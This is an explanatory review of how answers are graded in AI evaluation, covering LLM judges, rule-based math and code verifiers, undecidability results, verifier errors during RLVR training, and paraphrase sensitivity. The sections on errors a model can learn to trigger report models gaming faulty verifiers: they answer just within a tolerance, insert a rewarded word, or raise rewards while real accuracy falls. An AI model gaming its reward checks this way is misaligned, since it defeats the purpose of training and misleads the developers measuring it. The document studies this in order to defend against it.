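The average kappa between two people was 0.801. The highest for a model was 0.813, from Mixtral 8x22B. Of the 54 models, 27 reached the top tier, meaning that they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, or better. Larger models did not always agree better with people. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters had a kappa of 0.812, compared with 0.790 for a Llama model with 405 billion.

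Han and colleagues also explain why correlation is a poor test of a grader. A model that scored every answer 0.3 points lower than people did would still rank the answers in almost the same order. Its scores could therefore have a correlation of 0.95 with people's scores, even though its kappa might be only 0.45.

Mixtral can have a kappa above the human average without being a better grader than a person. People make occasional mistakes and have individual habits, so a model that always gives the typical verdict can agree with each of them more than they agree with each other, even when that verdict is wrong.

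In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) report that an NLI model grouped answers with 94% accuracy. They took 100 questions with ten answers each, had Claude 4.5 check the groups, and then reviewed its checks by hand. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* wrongly attributes this accuracy to LLM judges. The result is evidence for using entailment in both directions to group answers, not for comparing an answer with a reference.

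### How current benchmarks grade

According to Chandak and colleagues, Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and BrowseComp, which tests web research, use answer matching. BrowseComp and SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, also asked question writers for questions with a single, indisputable answer that would not change over time. This removes much of the difficulty before matching begins.

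Some researchers use several matchers. For open questions, *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) takes a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each of which is given the question, the reference and the response. In a check on 200 responses, the automatic grades agreed with the human majority about 95% of the time, while all three humans agreed with each other on only 88% of responses. A vote corrects a mistake that only one model makes, but it doesn't help if all three misinterpret an instruction in the same way.

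A matcher can also fail validation. *Not One Belief* set in advance how accurate its LLM judge had to be. The judge fell short, so the paper kept a simple string comparison as the main score and reported the judge's verdicts beside it. For long answers, where the string comparison was most likely to credit a name the answer had rejected, it also had a model read the full text.

### When the reference is the problem

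An answer may be true but less specific than the reference. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on legal questions answered by GPT-4o:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| Judge: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

People passed 72% of the answers and the judge only 62.1%. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers, which corresponds to a Scott's π of about 0.74. Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were consistent with the official answer but less complete, so the judge may have applied a stricter rule than the people did. If so, clearer instructions about how much detail an answer needs might close the gap, but more capable judges would not necessarily do so.

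When the reference is less specific than the answer, Chandak and colleagues' rule can credit invented detail, while Ellinger and Groh's can penalise correct detail that the question writer didn't record.

Sometimes the reference seems wrong because the reader has understood the question differently. One MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when nitrogen doubles in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. Gemma 3 answered 2.89 J/K, which is right for the gas alone. The reference answer is zero because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. A judge without the reference might well have accepted Gemma's answer.

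If the reference is wrong, a matcher that follows its instructions rejects the correct answer and passes any answer that repeats the mistake. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* lets its grader use its own knowledge to overrule the reference, but only sparingly. The restriction makes sense, because a grader that overrules the reference is judging correctness instead of comparing answers, so it must be able to answer the question itself.

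Faulty references matter more as models improve. Suppose that 3% of the references are wrong and that a model never makes the same mistake as the reference. If the model answers 70% of the questions correctly, only about 7% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it answers 97% correctly, about half are. Anyone comparing two models at that level has to read the answers marked wrong and check the references by hand.

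## Checking equivalence by rule, and training on the verdict

Sameness has a formal definition in mathematics and programming. Two expressions are equal if they have the same value whatever numbers replace their variables, and two programs are equivalent if they give the same output for every input. Even with these definitions, verifiers that apply fixed rules instead of using a language model reject many correct answers and occasionally accept wrong ones. These errors become more serious when developers use the verdicts to train a model, because the model can adapt to them.

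### How a rule-based verifier works

Suppose the reference answer is "1/2", and a model has written a page of working that ends with "0.50." in a box, including the full stop. A typical verifier goes through these stages:

1. **Extract.** It finds the final answer, usually by looking for the box that the prompt asked for, and ignores the working.
2. **Normalise.** It removes spaces, the full stop and any formatting that does not affect the value, which leaves "0.50".
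3. **Compare strings.** "0.50" and "1/2" differ, so it continues.
4. **Compare numbers.** Both equal 0.5, so the answer passes. Many verifiers also allow a small difference for rounding.
5. **Compare symbols.** If the answers contain variables, an algebra program subtracts one from the other and tries to simplify the result to zero. This is how (x + 1)² can match x² + 2x + 1.

Some verifiers skip stages. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular ones in *From Accuracy to Robustness* and found that one did little more than compare strings.

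Fixed rules also often fail when the right verdict depends on context. Huang and colleagues give the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of 90° and 0.5π, which are the same angle in different units. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, mention a verifier that rejects 12/36 when the reference is 1/3. Rejecting it is usually a mistake, but would be correct if the question asked for lowest terms. Similarly, if the task is to factorise x² − 1, a comparison of symbols would accept "x² − 1", which has the same value as the right answer but only repeats the question.

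### Why no program can settle every case

In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no program can decide for every pair of mathematical expressions whether they are equal. This holds even for expressions built from one variable, rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication, exponentials, sines and absolute values. Checking whether two expressions are equal amounts to checking whether their difference is always zero.

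A later version of the proof starts from equations in whole numbers. Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof in 1970 that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a whole-number solution. Sines connect these equations to Richardson's expressions, because sin(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number. With some work, one can turn any polynomial equation into an expression G(x) that falls below 1 somewhere if the equation has a whole-number solution, and never does otherwise. Now consider

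$$|G(x) - 1| - (G(x) - 1)$$

This expression is zero wherever G(x) is at least 1 and positive wherever G(x) is smaller. It is therefore zero everywhere exactly when the equation has no solution. A program that could always tell whether such an expression is zero everywhere could also solve Matiyasevich's problem, which is impossible.

No program can decide whether any two given programs are equivalent. For any program P, we can write one program that runs P and then prints 0, and another that prints 0 immediately. The two are equivalent exactly when P eventually finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for every P. The same is true of database queries. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) call two queries semantically equivalent if they return the same result on every database with a given layout, and note that this is undecidable in general.

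These theorems rule out a method that works for every pair, but many pairs are easy to compare. To compare two polynomials, for instance, a program can multiply them out and check that the terms match. Most answers to school and competition problems are about this simple. Most of the errors researchers have measured in verifiers have more ordinary causes than the limits these theorems set.

### Tests, bounded checks and proofs

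Since no general method exists, programmers usually run both programs on a sample of inputs and compare the outputs. Suppose a program should recognise leap years but checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The correct rule excludes years such as 1900 and 2100, which are divisible by 100 but not by 400. The two rules agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, so the faulty program will pass any test that uses only those years.

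Such gaps are common in benchmarks. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in verifiers. In one study, researchers gave the programming benchmark HumanEval 80 times as many tests, and models' scores fell by up to 28.9%. In another, the original tests for a similar benchmark, MBPP, accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. But when the researchers inspected those programs, only about half were wrong, so the larger set was also rejecting correct programs.

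Tests of database queries can also pass wrong queries and fail correct ones. A query that should list employees who earn more than $50,000 may omit that condition and still pass if everyone in the test database earns more. A correct query may fail because it calls a column "OrderCount" instead of "TotalOrders". Zeng and colleagues also define a weaker equivalence for business software, where two queries count as equivalent if they will most likely give the same results in practice, or if trivial edits would make them equivalent. In that setting, rejecting a useful query can be worse than accepting one with a small flaw.

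A bounded check covers every input up to some limit and settles the question only for those inputs, so a check of all years from 1901 to 2099 would still miss the leap-year error. If two queries differ, raising the limit to include ever larger databases will eventually turn up one on which their results differ, but if the queries are equivalent, the search never ends unless someone finds a proof.

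A proof covers all inputs at once. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, a small program called the kernel verifies every step. But the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not match the intended problem. For example, the kernel would accept a proof that the faulty program correctly finds all years divisible by four.

Mistakes in translation can be hard to notice. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Subtracting a number and adding it back therefore doesn't always return the original number. Other translations contain contradictory assumptions, which make any conclusion provable. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, which reported 4,833 possible faults and confirmed 398 of them by machine. Some faults made problems trivial, and others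 made them impossible.

Deciding whether a formal statement matches an informal problem requires someone to compare a text that has a formal definition with one that does not, which is the kind of judgement formal methods were supposed to avoid. Automating the translation helps only partly. Gupta and Joshi describe a system that translates answers into formal statements and then tries to prove them, and 15.5% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

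### An audit of four verifiers

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, measured verifiers' errors without asking anyone to judge the answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, including 2,000 artificial ones, and rewrote them in ways that cannot change their value, such as adding a space or using a different command for the same fraction. Any rejection is therefore a false split. Xin also made changes that do alter the value, such as adding one, so any acceptance is a false merge. Testing four verifiers on 43 kinds of change produced 307,420 verdicts.

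The table shows how often each verifier accepted rewrites that preserve the value. Xin's main figures count only the forms that a verifier claims to handle. The last column, calculated from Xin's detailed results, counts the same 31,266 rewrites for all four:

| Verifier | Accepted, in forms it claims to handle | Accepted, all rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String comparison from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 87% |
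| Strings, then numbers, then symbols | 87.3% | 87% |
| Math-Verify, default settings for LaTeX | 79.9% | 80% |
| Math-Verify, settings for plain expressions | 53.8% | 42% |

LaTeX is the notation that most models use for formulas. The string comparison has the highest score in the first column partly because it is not meant to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every rewrite of those kinds. When both are scored on the same rewrites, it does no better than the verifier that compares strings, numbers and symbols. Scores still vary widely between verifiers. The two versions of Math-Verify differ only in their settings, but they disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. A model's benchmark score can therefore depend on a setting that papers rarely report.

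With the default settings, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures, and hard mathematics caused few of these errors. For example, Math-Verify accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected the same fraction followed by a full stop. Better normalisation should fix most such cases.

The verifier that compares strings, numbers and symbols never rejected a correct rewrite, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them because it failed to process the text. A training program that treats a missing verdict as a failure would penalise those correct answers.

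This verifier also accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. It allows a relative error of up to 0.0001, and

$$\frac{|10{,}001 - 10{,}000|}{10{,}000} = 0.0001$$

It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The overall error rate of 16.0% doesn't show this pattern. Chandak and colleagues' tolerance of 1% had a similar effect on years. A relative tolerance makes sense for measurements, but not for counting the ways to arrange some objects, where being off by one is a typical mistake.

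### Errors on real answers

Models do not produce Xin's rewrites in equal numbers, so the percentages in the audit are not error rates for real outputs. Huang and colleagues tested their three verifiers on answers that models had written, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the accepted answers were correct, but on average the verifiers accepted only 86% of the correct answers. On a harder set of problems, they accepted 78%. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which could solve problems with more complicated solutions.

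In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked at 226,000 answers that a rule-based verifier had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted an answer as correct only if two language models agreed it was, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval instead of an inequality.

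The 38.5% figure is the share of the verifier's rejections that are mistaken. Some later work treats it as the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects, which can be much lower. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 answers are correct and that a verifier rejects 5% of those, along with all 100 wrong ones. Then 45 of its 145 rejections, or 31%, are mistaken.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

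In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the verdict controls how a model changes. The model writes several answers to a question, and the verifier gives each one a reward *r* of 1 or 0. GRPO, a widely used training method, then compares each reward with the others for the same question:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely. If two of eight answers pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so *A* is about 1.73 for the answers that pass and −0.58 for the rest. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the verifier marked every answer wrong for 50% of the questions, while their language-model annotators did so for only 35%. The model learned nothing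 from the 15% that made up the difference, which were hard questions it could have learned a lot from.

Researchers who study training call a false merge with the reference a false positive and a false split a false negative. To see how these affect learning, suppose that a verifier accepts wrong answers at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects correct ones at a rate ρ⁻, whatever the answers look like. A correct answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

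$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

If a share *a* of the answers is correct, the mean reward is ρ⁺ + *Ja*. Subtracting this mean, as GRPO does, leaves

$$\text{correct: } J(1-a), \qquad \text{wrong: } -Ja$$

A perfect verifier has a *J* of 1, which gives 1 − *a* and −*a*. Verifier errors therefore multiply the learning signal by *J*. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the signal's size, but not its direction.

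Gupta and Joshi report error rates for a rule-based verifier and a language model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

| Verifier | False positives (ρ⁺) | False negatives (ρ⁻) | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0% | 10.4% | 0.896 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.502 |

They took the figures from Cai and colleagues and do not name the language model, so its score may not be typical. In a separate test, the model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Its *J* is 0.588, close to that of the other language model, which mostly errs by accepting wrong answers.

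### What *J* predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, used a simplified model of GRPO to work out how *J* affects training. If *J* is positive, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero, and the checker's errors affect only how fast this happens. Rad and colleagues estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed. If *J* is zero, the model doesn't improve on average, and if it is negative, training makes the model worse.

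Their own equations suggest that the delay can be much longer. Late in training, the share of wrong answers falls in proportion to 1/*t*² with a perfect verifier, where *t* is the training time, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers. With the imperfect verifier, reducing the remaining mistakes by a factor of 100 takes 100 times as long instead of 10 times. In a training run of limited length, slower learning can therefore look the same as a lower final score.

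Experiments partly support the theory. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, so *J* was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with the correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although *J* was 0.4. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small Qwen models trained with added errors did worse than those trained without them, even with substantially more computation.

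The kind of error also matters. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiments with a *J* of 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. With correct rewards, it scored 20.8.

Some models improve without any useful reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards (*J* = 0) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but one possibility is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems before. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, so some apparent tolerance of errors may be specific to that family.

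### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The calculation of *J* assumes that errors do not depend on how an answer looks, but real verifiers make the same mistake whenever the same pattern appears. During training, a model can learn to produce that pattern more often or to avoid it, which changes the error rates. This is the basis for Gupta and Joshi's main conclusion that random errors mostly slow learning, while false positives that a model can learn to trigger can stall its progress or make its ability collapse.

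Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can check the answer exactly. They added errors to this perfect verifier and trained two models with each version. These are the percentages of correct answers on 500 new sums:

| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
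| No errors | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer that contains a chosen word | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random did limited damage, because no kind of wrong answer was more likely to be rewarded than another. With the 10% tolerance, the models learned to give answers close enough to be accepted. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, which brought *J* close to zero. Almost all answers then earned the same reward, so training did little to favor exact ones.

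The effect of rewarding a word depended on how the models used it. The word in the table was associated with a method that led to wrong answers, and rewarding it made the models lose the ability to add. With another word, which was associated with ordinary correct working, the models levelled off at 64.3% and 54.3%.

A verifier that makes fewer errors can still produce a worse model. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses by accepting them only above the correct answer, or only below it. This verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the trained models did worse, especially OLMo, probably because rewarding errors in one direction taught them to overestimate or underestimate.

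These results make the tolerance in Xin's audit look riskier. It is 0.0001, a thousand times tighter than the 10% in the table, but a good model's answers may already be that close. When Egashira and colleagues started with a model already trained to follow instructions, a tolerance of 0.0001 stalled its progress, and larger tolerances made it worse.

Models can usually learn to avoid false negatives by wording their answers in a way the verifier accepts. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums, though later than usual. This works only if an acceptable wording exists. If a verifier rejects every answer to a class of questions, the model cannot learn anything from them.

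The experiment used one simple task and deliberate errors, though a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Natural errors can have milder effects. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that trained models with MBPP's original tests, which accept some wrong programs. Training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher than with a stricter set of tests, but accuracy on new problems differed by only 0.20 points. The models did not learn to write more wrong programs that pass the tests.

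Language models used as verifiers are a greater concern, because they sometimes accept answers with no real content, and a model in training can discover this by itself. A verifier can have this flaw even if it agrees closely with human graders, since researchers measure agreement on a fixed set of answers and training produces new ones.

### Using a vote as the reference

When no reference answer exists, a model's own most common answer can serve as the reference, and the rewards can be more accurate than that answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. If the majority answer to a sum is wrongly 14 and another sample gives 15, which is also wrong, that sample correctly gets no reward. The rewards were mostly right because the wrong answers were scattered.

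As training makes the answers less scattered, this advantage disappears. In another run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the training reward kept rising. The model's answers to a question were increasingly the same wrong answer.

An outside check helps a lot. One method rewards the majority answer only if a program can prove it in Lean. Across nine benchmarks, a model trained this way scored 35.40 on average, compared with 35.56 for one trained with correct reference answers.

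### Remedies and the errors they address

If the error rates are known, a training program can correct the rewards for them. One of Cai and colleagues' two methods replaces each reward *r* with

$$\hat{r} = \frac{r - \rho^+}{J}$$

On average, this gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For the language model on MATH-500, a reward of 1 becomes about 1.32 and a reward of 0 about −0.67. The smaller *J* is, the more the division magnifies random variation. The correction also has to come after GRPO normalizes the rewards, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it exactly.

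The other method needs only the false-negative rate, which a training program can estimate by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a small language model. In a test where a verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, the method raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, it gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone. *Noise-corrected GRPO* likewise estimates how often rewards are wrong and adjusts the signal, and it reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either approach against false positives that a model can learn to trigger.

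Another remedy is to have a second checker review only the answers that the rules reject. Xu and colleagues' *TinyV*, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, does this. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. A similar design by Huang and colleagues added 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%.

A second opinion on rejections can only turn them into acceptances, so it removes false negatives but can add false positives. Suppose it accepts half of the correct answers that the rules rejected on MATH-500, but also 5% of the wrong ones. *J* barely changes, from 0.896 to 0.898, but false positives now make up nearly half of the combined error rate, and a model may learn to trigger them. According to Gupta and Joshi, *TinyV*'s false-positive rate is unreported. Huang and colleagues also found that a second verifier with better accuracy on fixed answers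 can be worse for training. With one they had trained specially for the task, rewards rose after about 450 steps while the model's real performance fell.

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) combines the verdicts of rules with a graded score from another model, so that partly correct or unusual answers can earn some credit. This makes checking less strict than using rules alone, but it adds a score that the model being trained could learn to inflate.

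Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier for only some of the training steps. When they used it on one step in ten, most runs that would have stalled only slowed down. To prevent collapse, they had to use it on every second step. Even then, the models usually kept the pattern that the faulty verifier rewarded and learned to combine it with correct answers. Developers who have a reliable but expensive verifier could use it this way, but many tasks have no reliable verifier.

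Repairing the tests may take less work. In a study that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers sampled 16 programs per task before training and used them to predict where faulty tests would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of those undeserved rewards.

Only seven of the studies in the survey tested a defence against learnable false positives during training, and each used one task or a few models. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positives and false negatives separately, on the model's own answers, at the start and end of training.

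## Testing whether a reworded question gets the same answer

Errors in both directions also matter when a researcher has no reference answer and compares a model's answers with each other. In a rewording test, misjudging whether the two prompts, or the two answers, mean the same thing can make the model look inconsistent.

### How the errors add up

Let *s* be the share of reworded questions on which the model's answer really changes. If the comparison method falsely merges a share *m* of the changed answers, it reports *s*(1 − *m*) real changes. If it falsely splits a share *f* of the unchanged answers, it reports another (1 − *s*)*f* changes that never happened. The observed rate is

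$$r = s(1-m) + (1-s)f$$

With *s* at 5%, *m* at 2% and *f* at 10%, the measured rate is 0.049 + 0.095, or 14.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Out of 1,000 questions, 144 would be counted as changed, of which 49 would be real changes and 95 would be differences in phrasing. False splits cause most of the error because most answers don't change, which gives the method many more chances to make them.

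A researcher who knows the error rates can solve for the true rate:

$$s = \frac{r-f}{1-m-f}$$

But the result depends heavily on *f*. Someone who believes *f* is 12% when it is 10% would estimate *s* at 2.8% instead of 5%.

Rewordings that change the question raise *s* itself. Suppose 6% of the rewordings do this, and half of those have a different correct answer. A model that gets everything right then changes its answer 3% of the time, and with the same *m* and *f* the measured rate is 12.6%.

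Random sampling also causes changes. Testers can turn it off, or repeat each prompt unchanged and subtract the changes they find.

### From PAWS and ParaRel to free text

PAWS, a dataset that Google researchers released in 2019, contains pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words. Some pairs mean the same thing and others don't, such as "The nurse called the doctor" and "The doctor called the nurse". A program that detects paraphrases by counting shared words fails on such pairs, and a filter for reworded questions that used this method would too.

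ParaRel, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, tested whether language models are consistent about facts. It words the same fact in several ways, each with a blank for the model to fill, like "Marie Curie was born in ___" and "Marie Curie's birthplace is ___". The models often filled the blanks inconsistently. Because the answers were single words, comparing them took little judgement about meaning.

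Faghih and colleagues tested free-text answers from 13 models on four benchmarks. They turned sampling off, graded the answer to every wording, and compared the verdict on the original question with the most common verdict across all its wordings. Average accuracy changed little between the two. GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the SimpleQA questions right in the original wording and 38.4% by the most common verdict, but the two verdicts differed on 13.9% of questions because gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

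The test compares verdicts, not answers. Two different wrong answers both count as "incorrect", so the test misses a change from one to the other. A switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" does count, because "not attempted" is a separate verdict for factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B's verdict on SimpleQA, for example, differed for 21.8% of questions, one of the largest figures, but the model was right on only 1.1% in the original wording and 0.6% by majority. At most 1.7% of questions can therefore have involved a correct answer, and nearly all the other differences were between answering wrongly and not answering.

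Faghih and colleagues propose having the model paraphrase the question to itself before answering, as a remedy. With this step, GPT-3.5's share of correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its share of wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. The main effect was that the model attempted more questions.

### Does the scoring create the sensitivity?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the sensitivity researchers have reported comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates differ in their instructions, option labels and requested answer format, but the wording of the question stays the same.

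For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method picks the option to which the model gives the highest probability and ignores what the model writes. If a template asks for a reply that starts "I have chosen option", those probabilities may poorly predict which option the model would name. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 with this method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemini 2.0 Flash instead compared the written answers with the reference, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Using GPT-4o-mini as the matcher gave almost the same results.

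Hua and colleagues also looked at whether the templates rank the models in the same order. In the first two columns below, 1 means that every template gives the same ranking. The last column comes from three students who graded one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, and shows how often the answer was right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12:

| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rigid scoring | Ranking agreement, LLM matching | Same verdict under all templates |
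|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

The first three rows compare the same four open models under both methods. With three commercial models added, LLM matching reaches 0.90 or more on all three benchmarks. But at least on ARC-Challenge, the added models score well above the others, which makes any ranking more stable. The four-model comparison is fairer, and its figure of 0.50 for LLM matching on GPQA Diamond is a big improvement but still too low to indicate a stable ranking.

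MATH is an exception. Its rules simplify expressions before comparing them, and they did as well as a language model, so the problem elsewhere is that the rules are too crude, rather than the use of rules in general.

The human grading is less reassuring than Hua and colleagues suggest. They treat it as proof that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but over all six benchmarks only 73% of questions got the same verdict 12 times. On the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. That doesn't take much instability per answer: if each answer had an independent 2.6% chance of departing from the usual verdict, about 27% of questions would have at least one departure. But it is not nothing, and average scores hide it. On MATH the ranking hardly moved, yet verdicts varied on 32% of questions. (The MATH templates also changed the worked examples in the prompt,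 which may explain part of this.)

The two papers conflict less than their titles imply. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, the students found mixed verdicts on 12% of questions (only six) when the template changed, and Faghih and colleagues found them on 18% when the question's wording changed. Hua and colleagues argue convincingly that bad scoring can cause huge swings in a benchmark score. But they never reworded the questions, so their experiment can't show that models are insensitive to such rewording.

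### The judge's own instructions

Replacing rigid scoring with a language model adds a second prompt, whose wording can also affect the score. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how AI systems recommend brands, makes this point in reply to Hua and colleagues and adds that a new prompt can change an answer's content as well as its format.

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording the instructions affected the answers of 25 LLM judges. It used 880 items that people had already labelled and gave each judge two versions of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also repeated an instruction unchanged to see how often the judge disagreed with itself, and subtracted that from the disagreement between the two versions.

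Rewording the instruction reduced how often AI judges repeated their answers by 18.1 percentage points when they rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, and 3.4 when they chose the more relevant of two passages. Judges from the same company tend to respond similarly, and after accounting for this, only the drops for coherence and truth clearly exceeded the 2 points that the researchers had set as meaningful. Claude Opus 4.7 repeated its coherence rating 91.6% of the time under the same instruction, but only 73.6% under the reworded one.

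One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its coherence rating for 37% of summaries when the instruction changed, and also for 37% when the same instruction was repeated. Without the repeat, all the rating changes under the new instruction would have looked like sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusion about judges this inconsistent, because so much noise can also hide a real effect.

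None of the four tasks is matching an answer to a reference, which probably leaves less room for interpretation than rating coherence. The study therefore shows that LLM judges can be sensitive, without showing how much of that sensitivity affects the scoring in *Flaw or Artifact?*

### Measurements on newer models

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each kind of alteration. Paraphrasing lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points, and word-level changes such as typos lowered it by 6.5. GPT-5 lost 5.7 points to paraphrasing and 9.3 to word-level changes, though it ran with minimal reasoning and may be steadier at its normal settings. None of the six open models lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrasing.

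GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues point out that its standardised language may have made the questions easier. People's own rewordings could cause larger drops in accuracy. They also attribute up to half of the variation in whether a model answers correctly to the prompt rather than the question's difficulty. That share is an upper limit because each model answered each prompt only once, so it includes variation from random sampling.

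Average accuracy doesn't show how many individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four systems that answer questions about tissue images. Paraphrasing had no detectable effect on accuracy, but 8% to 23% of answers changed. The questions were multiple-choice, so differences in how the answers were phrased can't explain much of this. A patient's diagnosis could therefore depend on how the doctor words the question, even when average accuracy stays the same.

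*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports an average of the same kind. Models said what they would deal with first, for example a watercolour or a spaniel in a waterproof coat, both out in the rain. Across 262 reworded prompts, four models showed no reliable shift in how often they put the living thing first. This supports the paper's overall finding about priorities, but it doesn't show that each dilemma got the same answer twice.

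### Did the question stay the same?

Most testers now have a language model write the rewordings. Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-mini a hint for each rewording, such as to reorder the clauses, use synonyms or adopt a polite, casual or confident tone. They dropped any version that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, then filtered the rest with an LLM judge and an NLI model. The judge was also GPT-4.1-mini, so it may miss mistakes in its own rewordings.

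Five people checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filter on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA but only 92.4% of those from GSM8K, the maths word problems. If the other 7.6% are rewordings that changed the problem, they could matter a great deal. With 8.4 rewordings per problem and independent errors, about half of the problems would have at least one faulty version:

$$1 - 0.924^{8.4} \approx 0.49$$

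GPT-4.1 had mixed verdicts on only 15.1% of these problems. In principle, faulty rewordings could account for every one.

Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with a stricter filter, under which GPT-5 also had to accept each rewording. These are the percentages of problems on which the original verdict differed from the majority:

| Model | First filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2.7 | 1.4 |
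| GPT-4.1 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 17.7 | 18.8 |

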